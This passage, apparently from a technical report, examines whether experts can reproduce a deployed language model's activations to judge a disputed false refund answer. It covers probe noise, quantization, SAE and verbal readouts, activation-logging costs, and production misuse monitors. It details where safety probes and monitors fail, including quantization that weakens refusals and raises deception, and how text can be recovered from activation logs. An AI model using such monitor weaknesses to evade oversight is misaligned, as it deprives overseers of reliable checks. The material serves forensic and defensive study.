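Sinha used probes on a different task, detecting whether a tool-using model had read, or was about to obey, malicious instructions hidden in material such as an email. On an initial set of 60 cases, running the model in BF16 on a different accelerator moved the probe's results by two cases. That is 3.3%, more than ten times Khatri's matched-token rate in BF16, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be below 1%. Both cases were borderline, which fits Khatri's finding that the noise mainly affects scores close to the threshold.

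### The score's distance from the threshold

An average over thousands of examples can't give the risk for one answer, which depends on how far its score is from the threshold.

Suppose the expert replays the answer under many configurations and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. If their average is m above the threshold, the share of replays that fall below it is

share below threshold = Φ(−m/σ)

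where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an invented standard deviation of 0.05, the shares are as follows.

| Average distance above the threshold | Share of replays below it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% |

About one replay in three would reverse the verdict in the first row, compared with about one in 30,000 in the last.

The original computation and the replay both have rounding error, so the expert should allow for both. If each varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. An expert who ran a single replay and got a score 0.20 above the threshold could estimate the chance that the original was below it at about 0.2%, assuming no other information about the score. Averaging 20 replays removes most of the replay's share of the noise and lowers the estimate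 to about 0.005%. For a score 0.02 above the threshold, the chance is 39% after one replay and about 35% after 20. The expert cannot settle a case this close by running more replays, because the original's rounding error remains unknown.

The expert has to measure σ for the particular model and probe, because the size of the noise in the vector doesn't reliably predict its effect on the score. As with steering, a change of δ in the activation moves a linear probe's score by w · δ, which for a δ of a given length is largest when δ points in the same direction as w. In the three-number example, the replay moved the score by 0.03, close to the maximum of 0.032 for a change of that length. If the errors in a vector of 8,192 numbers were random, they would mostly cancel out, and a typical change in the score would be about 1/90 of the maximum (1/√8192). But rounding errors are not entirely random.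 Khatri found that they tended to be larger in the directions where the activations varied most, and a probe may well use those directions.

The choice of token also matters. Among examples with matching text, the probes' accuracy fell from 94.6% at the last prompt token to 87.7% at the 20th generated token. Khatri takes this as a sign that scores at later tokens start closer to the threshold, so the same amount of noise can push more of them across it.

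### Readings that may be less stable

Khatri's small neural networks were about as stable as the linear probes, but some other methods depend on finer details of the vector or add randomness of their own.

#### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour readout assigns the disputed activation the most common label among the labelled activations closest to it. If three of the five nearest are labelled "true" and two "false", replacing one neighbour can reverse the result.

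Khatri compared each example's 10 nearest neighbours between runs, dividing the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either. At the last prompt token, the average was 0.95 in BF16 and 0.99 in FP16. Replacing one of the 10 neighbours gives 9/11, or 0.82, so an average of 0.95 corresponds to roughly one replacement in every four examples. Smaller groups of neighbours were less stable than larger ones. Khatri did not test the verdicts of a probe that takes a vote among the neighbours, and many replacements would leave the vote unchanged. An expert who uses such a probe should report the vote count for every replay, and could use a larger group of neighbours.

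#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, describes an activation vector as a combination of features from a dictionary of many thousands, most of which are at zero for any given token. Researchers try to give each feature a meaning, such as "refund policy". In a common design, the strength of feature j is

strength(j) = max(0, w_j · (h − b) + c_j)

where training fixes w_j, b and c_j. Each feature therefore behaves like a linear probe with its own threshold. A strong feature should survive a replay, while one that is barely active may disappear.

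Comparing the complete set of active features is riskier. If 100 features are active and each has an independent 0.5% chance of dropping out, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A top-k SAE always keeps the same number of features active, so each newly active feature also displaces another, as Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. When they added adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", the SAE also lost features that had been active for the noun alone, although people would normally think of this as adding a property to the same object.

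The best evidence on weak features comes from rounding a model's weights, which is a much bigger disturbance than changing the batch size. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) kept the SAE and the tokens fixed and compared features before and after rounding. With 6-bit weights, 51% of the active features in Gemma-2-2B still closely followed their original pattern. This was true of 92% of features in the quarter with the highest peak strength, but only 5% in the quarter with the lowest. Duan also compared an unrounded model with itself on the same tokens and found no change, so the measurement adds no noise of its own, but this does not show what a different batch size would do.

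The choice of SAE can matter more than the replay. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that about 70% of features differ between SAEs trained on the same model and data with different random seeds.

 

That paper, published in 2026, attributes part of the disagreement to how each SAE divides a single direction into features. That direction accounts for most of the variation in the middle layers. The features that recur across SAEs seem to be the important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that these features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. Two experts with different SAEs could still describe bit-for-bit identical activations differently, so each should preserve the exact SAE they used and check whether the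 feature they rely on appears in other SAEs.

#### Descriptions in words

Some newer tools translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The first model samples at a temperature of 1, so it can describe the same vector differently each time. Fixing the random seed would make the description repeatable, but another seed might produce a different description.

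The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could verify only statements about the text the model had read. They found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They also found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026), however, reports that the standard training method adds more unsupported details as the descriptions become more useful.

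Sinha's results show how much information can be lost when activations are translated into descriptions. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.853 for predicting whether the model would obey a malicious instruction. A classifier given one description of each activation reached 0.570, and pooling three descriptions raised this to 0.704. Some descriptions also contained invented details, including a savings balance in a case about a yoga class.

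Other tools answer questions about an activation, so their output can also vary with the wording of the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions slightly, evaluation scores shifted by up to 10% in either direction. In the refund case, an expert who asked "Did the model know that the fee was non-refundable?" would also be suggesting an answer. With any of these tools, the expert should keep every description, including those that omit or contradict the relevant statement, and report how often the statement appears.

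### Reporting the spread of scores

The expert should replay the recorded refund answer under several configurations that the host could plausibly have used, varying the batch size, the number of GPUs and the kernels, because repeating one deterministic configuration gives the same result each time. Some replays should feed in the recorded answer one token at a time, as during decoding. If all the replays process the answer in a single pass, they could share an error that comparing them would not reveal.

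The report should give the raw score from each replay, the threshold, the scores' average distance from the threshold, and their spread. Raw scores are easier to compare than the 0-to-1 values the logistic function produces. A difference of 0.05 in the raw score changes the logistic value by about 0.012 near the threshold, but by less than 0.001 when the raw score is 4.

The expert should also explain where the threshold came from, because a score far from a badly chosen threshold would make the verdict look more certain than it is. Sinha's probe scored every case in which the model had read an attack but not obeyed it higher than every clean case, yet a fixed threshold of 0.5 flagged 18 of the 40 clean cases.

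Suppose the probe's threshold is 0, and 24 replays of the refund answer give scores from 0.11 to 0.31, with an average of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The expert can report that rounding is very unlikely to have changed the verdict. A wrong system prompt or a missing adapter could still have shifted all 24 scores together, and the spread would not show it. If the average were 0.02 with the same standard deviation, about eight of the 24 replays would fall below the threshold. The expert should then report that the score is too close to the threshold to call, even though most of the replays gave the same verdict.

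## Can an expert examine a full-precision copy if the service ran a quantized one?

The host may have served the refund assistant from a quantized model, a copy whose weights are stored in fewer bits, while the developer's archive holds only the 16-bit original, or full-precision parent. The two models usually give similar answers, but they compute different functions, and replaying the parent shows only what the parent represents. The expert can use the parent as evidence about the quantized model only after showing that the differences between them are unlikely to change the probe's result on the refund answer.

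### Why quantization error repeats

Suppose a small part of the model has the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.91 and 0.07, and the host stores them as 4-bit integers from −7 to 7. The software first sets a scale from the largest weight:

scale = 0.91 / 7 = 0.13

It then divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number. When the model runs, the engine multiplies that number by the scale.

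| Original weight | Divided by 0.13 | Stored integer | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.13 |
| −0.53 | −4.08 | −4 | −0.52 |
| 0.91 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.91 |
| 0.07 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.13 |

If all four inputs are 1, the output is the sum of the weights, which is 0.57 for the parent and 0.65 for the quantized model on every run and every machine. An expert can average out much of the rounding noise that Khatri measured, but averaging 1,000 replays of the parent would only give a more precise estimate of the parent's 0.57.

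The expert can't correct the error by subtracting 0.08 either, because the error depends on the input. With inputs of 1, 0, 0 and −1, the parent gives 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05 and the quantized model gives 0.13 − 0.13 = 0. Quantization can shift a probe's score, just as steering or fine-tuning can. Replays of the parent could therefore agree closely with one another even if the deployed model's score was on the other side of the threshold.

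### What "4-bit" and "8-bit" leave out

A single large weight can make the scale too coarse for all the others. If the same group contained a weight of 9.1, the scale would be 1.3 and the four original weights would become 0, 0, 1.3 and 0. Most formats avoid this by giving each row or small block of weights its own scale. With a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, a 4-bit model needs 4.5 bits per weight.

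Quantizing to 8 bits produces much less error. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), a study of how robust trained weights are to quantization, calculates the 8-bit scale for each output channel by dividing the channel's largest weight by 127. Applying this method to the four example weights gives a sum of 0.573.

Integer formats have evenly spaced values, while floating-point formats have finer steps near zero and coarser ones further away. The most common 8-bit floating-point format, FP8 with three fraction bits, has steps of 0.125 between 1 and 2, which is 16 times as coarse as BF16. A common 4-bit floating-point format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. With a scale of 0.91 / 6, it gives 0.68 for the example's sum instead of 0.65. NF4, another 4-bit format, spaces its 16 values to suit weights that follow a bell curve. The label "4-bit" therefore doesn't identify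 the function the service ran.

The rounding method matters too. *When Flat Minima Fail* explains that two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use a small set of sample texts, called calibration data, to reduce the damage from rounding. In the example, such a method might round 0.07 down to 0 because that makes the sum 0.52, which is closer to 0.57 than 0.65 is. Different sample texts can produce different weights, even with the same parent and format.

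### When the cache and activations are quantized

In weight-only quantization, the engine rounds the stored weights but computes with 16-bit activations. A host can also quantize the KV cache to fit more conversations into memory. The model then reads rounded keys and values for the refund terms when it processes "is". Quantizing the cache doesn't change the weight file, so the file's hash would match even if the expert replayed the answer with an unquantized cache and got different activations. A single-pass replay could also produce different activations if the engine used newly computed keys before rounding them. The expert can avoid this mismatch by feeding in the recorded answer one token at a time with the host's cache format.

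Cache quantization can change a model's behaviour in ways that general quality measures miss. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found sharp drops in how often the models refused requests. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. In their account, the losses depend on whether the parts of the vector that carry refusal overlap with unusually large values that the quantizer has to accommodate. They didn't test truthfulness probes.

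Quantizing activations is harder because their size varies with the text. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, a 2026 comparison of number formats on Qwen3-8B, reports that 4-bit integer activations had a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels in nearly all layers. At 10 decibels, the error vector is about 32% as long as the activation. Khatri's median for batch-size noise in the same model was about 1%, although the two studies measured different activations.

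The scale can be set in several ways. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) sets one fixed scale per tensor (an array of numbers) before deployment, from the largest value in the calibration data. An expert who has those scales can reuse them. *PulseQuant* (2026), which concerns video models, computes a separate scale for each token, so other tokens can't affect it. The hardest scale to reproduce is a single one computed live from the largest value among all the tokens in a batch.

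Suppose the engine rounds the example activation (0.4, 1.0, −0.6) to 4 bits. (Real engines normally round the inputs to matrix multiplications, not the residual stream that a probe reads.) With its own scale of 1/7, the vector becomes about (0.43, 1.00, −0.57), and the probe's score is −0.93 instead of −1.0. If it shares a scale with another customer's token whose activation contains the value 7, the scale becomes 1, the vector becomes (0, 1, −1), and the score is −2.0. Batch-invariant kernels can't correct this because the scale depends on the other customer's text. Even with no other customers, a one-pass replay would set the scale from the whole conversation, while the service would have set it from one new token at a time.

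### Models whose original is the low-precision version

Developers sometimes train or release a model in quantized form. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 with FP8 weights, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in a 4-bit format. If the refund service ran one of these releases as published, a 16-bit version would be an altered copy of the original.

Quantization-aware training is one way to make such a model. The developer rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. The training software usually also keeps a finer version of each weight so that small updates can accumulate. In the example, training might leave the fine weight at 0.07 because the model works well with the rounded value of 0.13. Running the model with the fine weights would then compute a function the developer never intended to serve.

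A separately trained full-precision version is no better as a substitute for the quantized model. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) trains matched models with and without quantization-aware training and treats the difference between their weights as a vector that can be added to other models. The matched models therefore differ by more than the final rounding.

An unpacked copy stores the quantized values (0.13, −0.52, 0.91 and 0.13) in a 16-bit file. Engineers often make one because more software can run it. If the service quantized only the weights, the unpacked copy computes the same function as the quantized model, apart from ordinary rounding noise, so an expert can safely examine it. If the service also quantized activations or the KV cache, the expert has to add those steps back. An expert can't tell from a file's number format alone whether it contains the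 parent's weights or unpacked ones.

### Do quantized models keep the same internal information?

Counts of individual neurons suggest that much of a model's general structure survives quantization. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 16-bit, 8-bit and NF4 versions of six models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. In OPT-6.7B's first layer, 23.35% of neurons were never active across a dataset in 16 bits, compared with 23.43% in 4 bits. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to predictions changed more. It fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in 4 bits in the three Mistral-7B layers examined, but rose in some smaller models.

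Singh and Sajjad saw no drastic change that would discourage people from using quantization, but their conclusion is about deployment. Two models can have the same number of inactive neurons and still represent the refund claim differently, and the study didn't use probes.

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained truthfulness probes in *Quantized but Deceptive?*. They asked the original Llama-3.1-8B and a 4-bit AWQ version to judge simple statements as true or false, and recorded the activations just before the answer. The probes were logistic regressions trained on five topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested on a sixth, with each topic held out in turn. In both versions, probe accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off near 100% in the upper ones, even when the prompt told the model to lie.

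These probes were retrained on the activations of the model under test. They show that the 4-bit model still separates true statements from false ones, but the separation might have moved, so an old probe could miss it. The statements were also simple factual claims supplied in the prompt, unlike an assistant's own claim about a booking fee.

Similar internal information didn't guarantee similar answers. On statements joined by "and", the original Qwen2.5-14B was right 91.8% of the time. A 4-bit GPTQ version scored 93.4% and a 4-bit AWQ version scored 73.7%, so knowing only that the host ran "Qwen2.5-14B in 4 bits" wouldn't establish which of the two it used.

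Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed two vectors at each precision in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One vector separates positive from negative text, and the other separates long reasoning from short. Gemma-2-9B had only the second. Cosine similarity to the 16-bit vectors was 0.989–0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945–0.990 for the NF4 vectors. A similarity of 1 means identical directions, and 0.945 corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. They left testing the 16-bit vectors on the quantized models for later work.

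Quantization can also preserve a direction while greatly reducing a model's ability. Without steering, Mistral-7B's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5% when quantized to NF4.

### Probes carried over unchanged

An expert with an existing probe needs to know whether it works on the quantized model without retraining. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the BF16 activations of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to altered versions of the same models. The probes used activations from the last prompt token at six layers. They detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts a model should refuse.

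The table includes fine-tuning for comparison. LoRA is a common kind of adapter, and QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a model quantized to NF4. W8A8 means 8-bit weights and activations.

| Change to the model | Number of tests | Median change in AUC | Tests that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 weights | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ or AWQ weights (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% |
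| W8A8 (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| QLoRA adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% |

In 16 of the 840 quantization tests, the probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05, and no probe's AUC fell below 0.70. This is encouraging for an expert who has a probe from the parent model and a copy of the quantized model. It's less reassuring if the travel company trained an adapter on a quantized base, since the probe would also have to keep working with the adapter applied. Duan didn't test truthfulness probes or count how many individual verdicts changed. Some internal readings, such as the weak SAE features in Duan's separate study, are more fragile than linear probes.

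The missing count matters because verdicts can change while the AUC stays almost the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a newer release. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC of every probe in their main comparison, including that one, changed by less than 0.006. A new release is a larger change than quantization, so these figures don't predict what would happen in the refund case.

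Scores on ordinary benchmarks can't replace testing the probe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) identifies ten cases where a quantized model kept acceptable quality scores while its refusals got materially worse. Four standard probes failed to separate the dangerous cases from the others.

### If the same quantized file survives

The expert should replay the refund answer through this file, with the same cache and activation settings, even if a full-precision parent is also available. The expert can then claim to have reproduced the deployed model's state to within rounding noise, just as with a replay of an unquantized model. If the host computed one activation scale for each batch, the expert should also vary the other requests in the batch and report how much the score changes.

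If the probe was trained on the full-precision model, the expert should check it separately by running labelled examples through both models and reporting how many of the probe's verdicts change. If too many change, the simplest remedy is to retrain the probe on the quantized model.

Another remedy is realignment, which uses unlabelled examples to learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan found that this repaired all 111 probes that needed it in a test on fine-tuned models. But Shire and Kim found that the probe's threshold was often still wrong afterwards, even when the ranking was good. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first part of their study. The expert should choose the examples and the threshold before looking at the score for the refund answer.

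### If only the parent and the recipe survive

The recipe must give the format, block size, rounding method, software version and any layers the host left unquantized. If the host only rounded each weight to the nearest value, the expert can repeat the calculation and should get the same weights. If the new file's hash matches that of the host's quantized file, this confirms the weights are the same, and the expert can work as if the original file had survived. A different hash wouldn't prove that the weights differ, because a different date or label stored in the file also changes the hash.

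Reproducing a model quantized with GPTQ or AWQ also requires the calibration data. Without the exact texts, the expert can only produce models similar to the deployed one. Small changes in the scale can affect how weights near a rounding boundary are rounded. In the example, 0.07 divided by 0.13 is 0.54, which rounds to 1. With a scale of 0.145, the result is 0.48, which rounds to 0.

The expert could make ten quantized versions of the parent model, each with a different set of calibration texts, and replay the refund answer through each. If the parent scores −1.0 and the quantized versions score between −1.2 and −0.8, the expert can say that models made with the recorded recipe consistently represented the claim as not true, but shouldn't say that this was the exact state of the deployed model. If the scores fall on both sides of zero, the lost calibration data could have determined whether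 the deployed model's score was positive or negative.

### If nobody knows the recipe

The parent is then the only certain starting point. Activations read from the parent can show what it represented when given the recorded text, but the parent might not have written that text. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports a significant rise in deceptive answers after 4-bit integer quantization, so quantization could have caused the false refund claim.

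The expert can still test how much the choice of quantization recipe matters by making several plausible versions, such as INT8, FP8, NF4, GPTQ and AWQ, and testing cache quantization on each. If the full-precision copy gave "refundable" a probability of 0.05 and two of the 4-bit versions gave it 0.40, that would suggest quantization could have contributed to the error, but it wouldn't show that the host used either version. Log probabilities recorded at the time might rule out some versions.

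If every version gives the same verdict with scores well away from the threshold, the expert can report that the verdict didn't depend on which of the tested quantization recipes was used. This agreement doesn't give a probability that the deployed model would have produced the same verdict, because the expert chose the recipes and the host may have used a different one. If the versions disagree, the expert can describe the full-precision model's state but should not give a verdict on the model that answered the customer.

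## Could providers record activations while serving users?

If the host had saved the vector at "is" when the assistant answered the customer, the expert could apply a probe to the original numbers, however the host had quantized the model. That vector takes only 16 KB at one layer. But the host couldn't have known which answer someone would dispute eight months later, so it would have had to save vectors from every conversation.

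### How much space the vectors take

The size per token is the number of layers, times the numbers in each vector, times the bytes per number. A model with the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, running in a 16-bit format, needs

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.31 MB for the residual stream after every layer. The KV cache is a quarter of that size because groups of attention heads share their keys and values. Each layer stores one key and one value of 1,024 numbers each, which comes to 80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 328 KB.

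Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) write in *IMMACULATE*, which presents a method for auditing language model services, that a large service may process billions of requests a day. One billion requests of 1,000 tokens each would total a trillion tokens. The last column of the table gives the monthly bill for storing 30 days of that traffic at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, excluding backups and network costs.

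| What the host saves | Per token | 1,000 tokens | A trillion tokens | Monthly bill for 30 days of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, every layer | 1.31 MB | 1.31 GB | 1.31 million TB | $786 million |
| KV cache | 328 KB | 328 MB | 328,000 TB | $197 million |
| Residual stream, one layer | 16 KB | 16 MB | 16,400 TB | $9.8 million |
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 4 KB | 4 TB | $2,400 |
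| Token id | 4 bytes | 4 KB | 4 TB | $2,400 |

A thirty-day retention period would have been too short for the refund case. Keeping one layer's activations for eight months would cost about $79 million a month, compared with about $19,000 a month for the token ids.

The host could save money by recording only the vectors from which the model chose its answer tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that most of the tokens a service processes are in prompts. If prompts make up nine tokens in ten, the eight-month bill for one layer falls to about $7.9 million a month. The expert would then have the vector at "is" but none from the refund terms.

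Recording activations for long prompts takes an especially large amount of storage. Some test prompts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* average more than 900,000 tokens. On the 70-billion-parameter model, one prompt of that length would produce about 15 GB of vectors at a single layer and 1.2 TB across all layers.

The number format also affects the size of a recording. Khatri converted every vector to 32 bits before saving it, which is convenient for research but doubles the size of a BF16 recording without adding information. An 8-bit recording would be half the size of a BF16 one, but the rounding would add error absent from the original computation.

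### Reading activations without keeping them

Google and Anthropic already run probes on live conversations. A probe uses each activation vector only while computing a score, so these systems avoid nearly all of the storage that recording activations would require. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes activations as normally "used, then discarded".

Anthropic's probe screens for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads activations from every layer while the model writes, and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged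 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the complete system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

The probe smooths its scores so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. After each token, it updates a running average:

new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × previous average

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds. The system only has to store the previous average, a single number. Even if Anthropic logged the final value, an expert could not use it to tell which token had raised the score.

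Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also compare the computation needed by a probe with that needed by a separate classifier. In a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters, used as the classifier, needs about 8 billion. The probe performs two operations per number, and a 16-bit format stores each number in two bytes, so saving the same vectors would take about 377,000 bytes per token. A modern GPU can perform hundreds of trillions of operations per second, while a fast drive can write only a few billion bytes per second, so reading the activations with a probe takes much less time than saving them.

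Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its best designs cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. They use activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. The study covers only the user's input, not the model's answer.

Neither system would have produced a useful record of the refund answer. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of the month's research, points out that both focus on misuse. A log of their scores would probably have shown only that a question about a booking fee was unrelated to weapons or hacking. To help the expert, the host would have needed to run a truthfulness probe on the answer while the model was writing it.

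### What an expert can do with each kind of record

A saved score is a poor substitute for the vector because very different vectors can have the same score. In the three-number example, the probe gave the vector (0.4, 1.0, −0.6) a score of −1.0, but it would give (0, 0.5, 0) the same score. Suppose researchers later develop a better probe, with the formula

score = first number + second number − 1

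It gives 0.4 for the first vector and −0.5 for the second, so the verdicts differ. An expert who has only the old score of −1.0 can't tell which verdict is right.

Keeping several scores helps only if someone chose the right ones in advance. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's runs with and without a supplied document to detect whether the model saw that document in training. They reduce each comparison to one number per selected layer, roughly 10 to 20 in all. The numbers are compact enough for a prototype audit server, but the method can't establish which source the model used for a particular answer. An expert also couldn't convert these numbers into a truthfulness score, because the two measure the vectors along different directions.

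A vector saved at one layer can be tested with any new probe that reads that layer, but the host has to choose the layer before anyone knows which will be most useful. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave their probe fewer layers, it missed more attacks. The best version read all the layers and missed about 1.4% of attacks. A truthfulness probe might need fewer layers than this weapons probe, but the result shows the risk of saving only one.

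The KV cache doesn't contain the residual stream, but it lets the expert recompute it for a single token. With the original weights and the cached keys and values for "Yes, the booking fee", the expert can feed in the token "is" and compute only that step. The keys and values would still contain the rounding errors from the original run, so the only new errors would come from the last step, whereas a full replay would recompute everything. At 328 KB per token, a cache for the whole 3,000-token conversation would take about 1 GB.

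Even with a recording of every layer, the expert would need the model itself in order to use a probe that reads an added question, or to test whether removing the refund terms changed the score. Training a new probe also requires labelled activations from the same model, which nobody can produce once the weights are gone. Before deleting a model, a developer could save the vectors from every layer at one token position for 10,000 labelled statements. At 1.31 MB per statement, this would take about 13 GB.

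### Recording only some conversations

A service could save vectors only when a probe flags a conversation. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, saving every layer of the flagged traffic would produce about 655 TB per trillion tokens served, instead of 1.31 million TB for all traffic. Saving only one layer would reduce the total to about 8 TB.

The flag may come too late, since the engine could already have overwritten the vectors for earlier tokens by the time the score rises. To avoid this, the service would have to hold each conversation's vectors until the answer was complete. For 200 simultaneous conversations of 3,000 tokens each, the vectors would take about 10 GB for one layer and about 786 GB for all layers. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, most of which holds the weights and the KV cache.

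More fundamentally, the flag has to detect the kind of answer that people later dispute. A weapons probe would miss the refund answer. A truthfulness probe might miss it too, especially if the model represented the false statement as true. The recordings would then come mostly from flagged answers, and an expert would have little to study when someone disputed an unflagged one.

A customer's complaint is a better trigger, although by then the original activations will be gone. The host can still replay the conversation immediately, while it is running the same weights, engine, adapter and type of GPU. If the refund customer had complained two weeks after the chat, the host could have saved every layer of that replay in about 3.9 GB. A thousand such complaints a day would take about 3.9 TB of storage a day. The host should label the saved activations as a replay, but replaying this early avoids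 most of the problems caused by waiting eight months.

### Getting activations out of a serving engine

Engineers need extra software to copy the vectors out before the engine overwrites them. In December 2025, vLLM (2025) described extracting them directly from the engine as "non-trivial". Engineers could either run the model in a different library, which was slower and could compute slightly different activations, or modify vLLM and keep their changes working as the engine evolved.

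In 2026, vLLM 0.18.0 added a built-in way to extract hidden states. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that it builds on speculative decoding. Some draft models use the main model's hidden states to predict the next tokens, so vLLM could already pass those states to a draft model. The new feature attaches a fake draft model that makes no predictions and only copies the hidden states into its own part of the KV cache. A component called a connector then writes them to a file with the token ids.

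The files are large even for a small model. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take 268 MB for about 8,000 tokens, too much to include in an ordinary API response. The feature was designed to add no overhead when off, because most services don't need the vectors.

The first version can't record answers as users receive them, since it saves only the vectors for prompt tokens. Its connector also makes the engine wait while it writes to disk, a limitation the developers are working to remove. These limits matter much less for a replay. The expert can submit the recorded prompt and answer as one prompt, ask for a single new token, and get a file with the vectors for the whole conversation. According to vLLM's guide *Hidden State Extraction*, the saved vectors do not include the model's final normalisation, so if the probe reads the last layer, the expert also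 has to check whether its training data was prepared the same way.

Another tool, DMI, records during both prefill and decode, so it can capture the vectors from which a model chooses each word of its answer. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written by DMI's own developers, compared it with vLLM's feature on Qwen3-4B. vLLM's feature saved 37 tensors per request, while DMI collected data from about 438 points in each pass through the model, including queries, keys, values and the inputs and outputs of each MLP. DMI saved about 13 times as much data per token. At the same ratio, it would save about 17 MB per token for the 70-billion-parameter model.

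DMI still doesn't save the full table of how strongly each token attends to every other token when the model uses fast attention kernels. These kernels never write the table out, so neither tool can copy it without changing the kernel. An expert who wanted to know how strongly "is" attended to the refund terms would have to calculate it separately.

Whether recording slows a service down depends on how fast the service can move the data. Suppose a server processes 10,000 tokens per second, including prompts. Saving one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model would require writing about 164 MB per second, which a single solid-state drive can handle. Saving every layer would require writing 13 GB per second, which would take several drives running continuously.

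Guo and colleagues offer some evidence that providers can record part of the computation without slowing a service much. Their prototype, built on vLLM, records the logits used to choose each token and expert and commits to them with a cryptographic hash, which reduced throughput by about 1%. They designed it to detect cheaper substitute models and false billing, so the result doesn't show the overhead of writing the residual stream to disk for every user.

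### Can someone recover the text?

An activation log can reveal a conversation almost as fully as a transcript, even if it contains no text. Before the first layer, each token's vector is a row from the model's embedding table, possibly with information about its position added. Anyone with the table can find the matching row and identify the token.

Later vectors also contain information about earlier tokens, but they are still enough to identify the current one. Khatri compared vectors after the third layer in pairs of runs. The relative distance between the vectors was typically about 0.003 when both runs were processing the same token, compared with about 1 when the tokens differed.

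Someone with the weights and a vector for every token could therefore recover the text by trial and error:

1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model as the first token, and keep the one whose vector matches the log.
2. With that token fixed, try every token in the second position.
3. Continue to the end of the conversation.

Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token text would take at most about 128 million attempts. If the log came from the middle layer, each attempt would need only half the model, or about 70 billion operations. A GPU that sustained 400 trillion operations per second could make all the attempts in a little over six hours. Trying likely tokens first would be much faster.

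This estimate assumes that the correct token always matches best. Khatri's distances support that assumption at the third layer, but deeper vectors may not separate the candidates as clearly. An attacker with only a few vectors from a conversation couldn't follow the text from the beginning. But even a single vector can reveal something about the topic, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details.

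Logits can reveal text too. Khatri did not log the token ids, but later recovered the generated token at each recorded position by choosing the one with the highest stored logit. With random sampling, this method would sometimes pick the wrong token.

 

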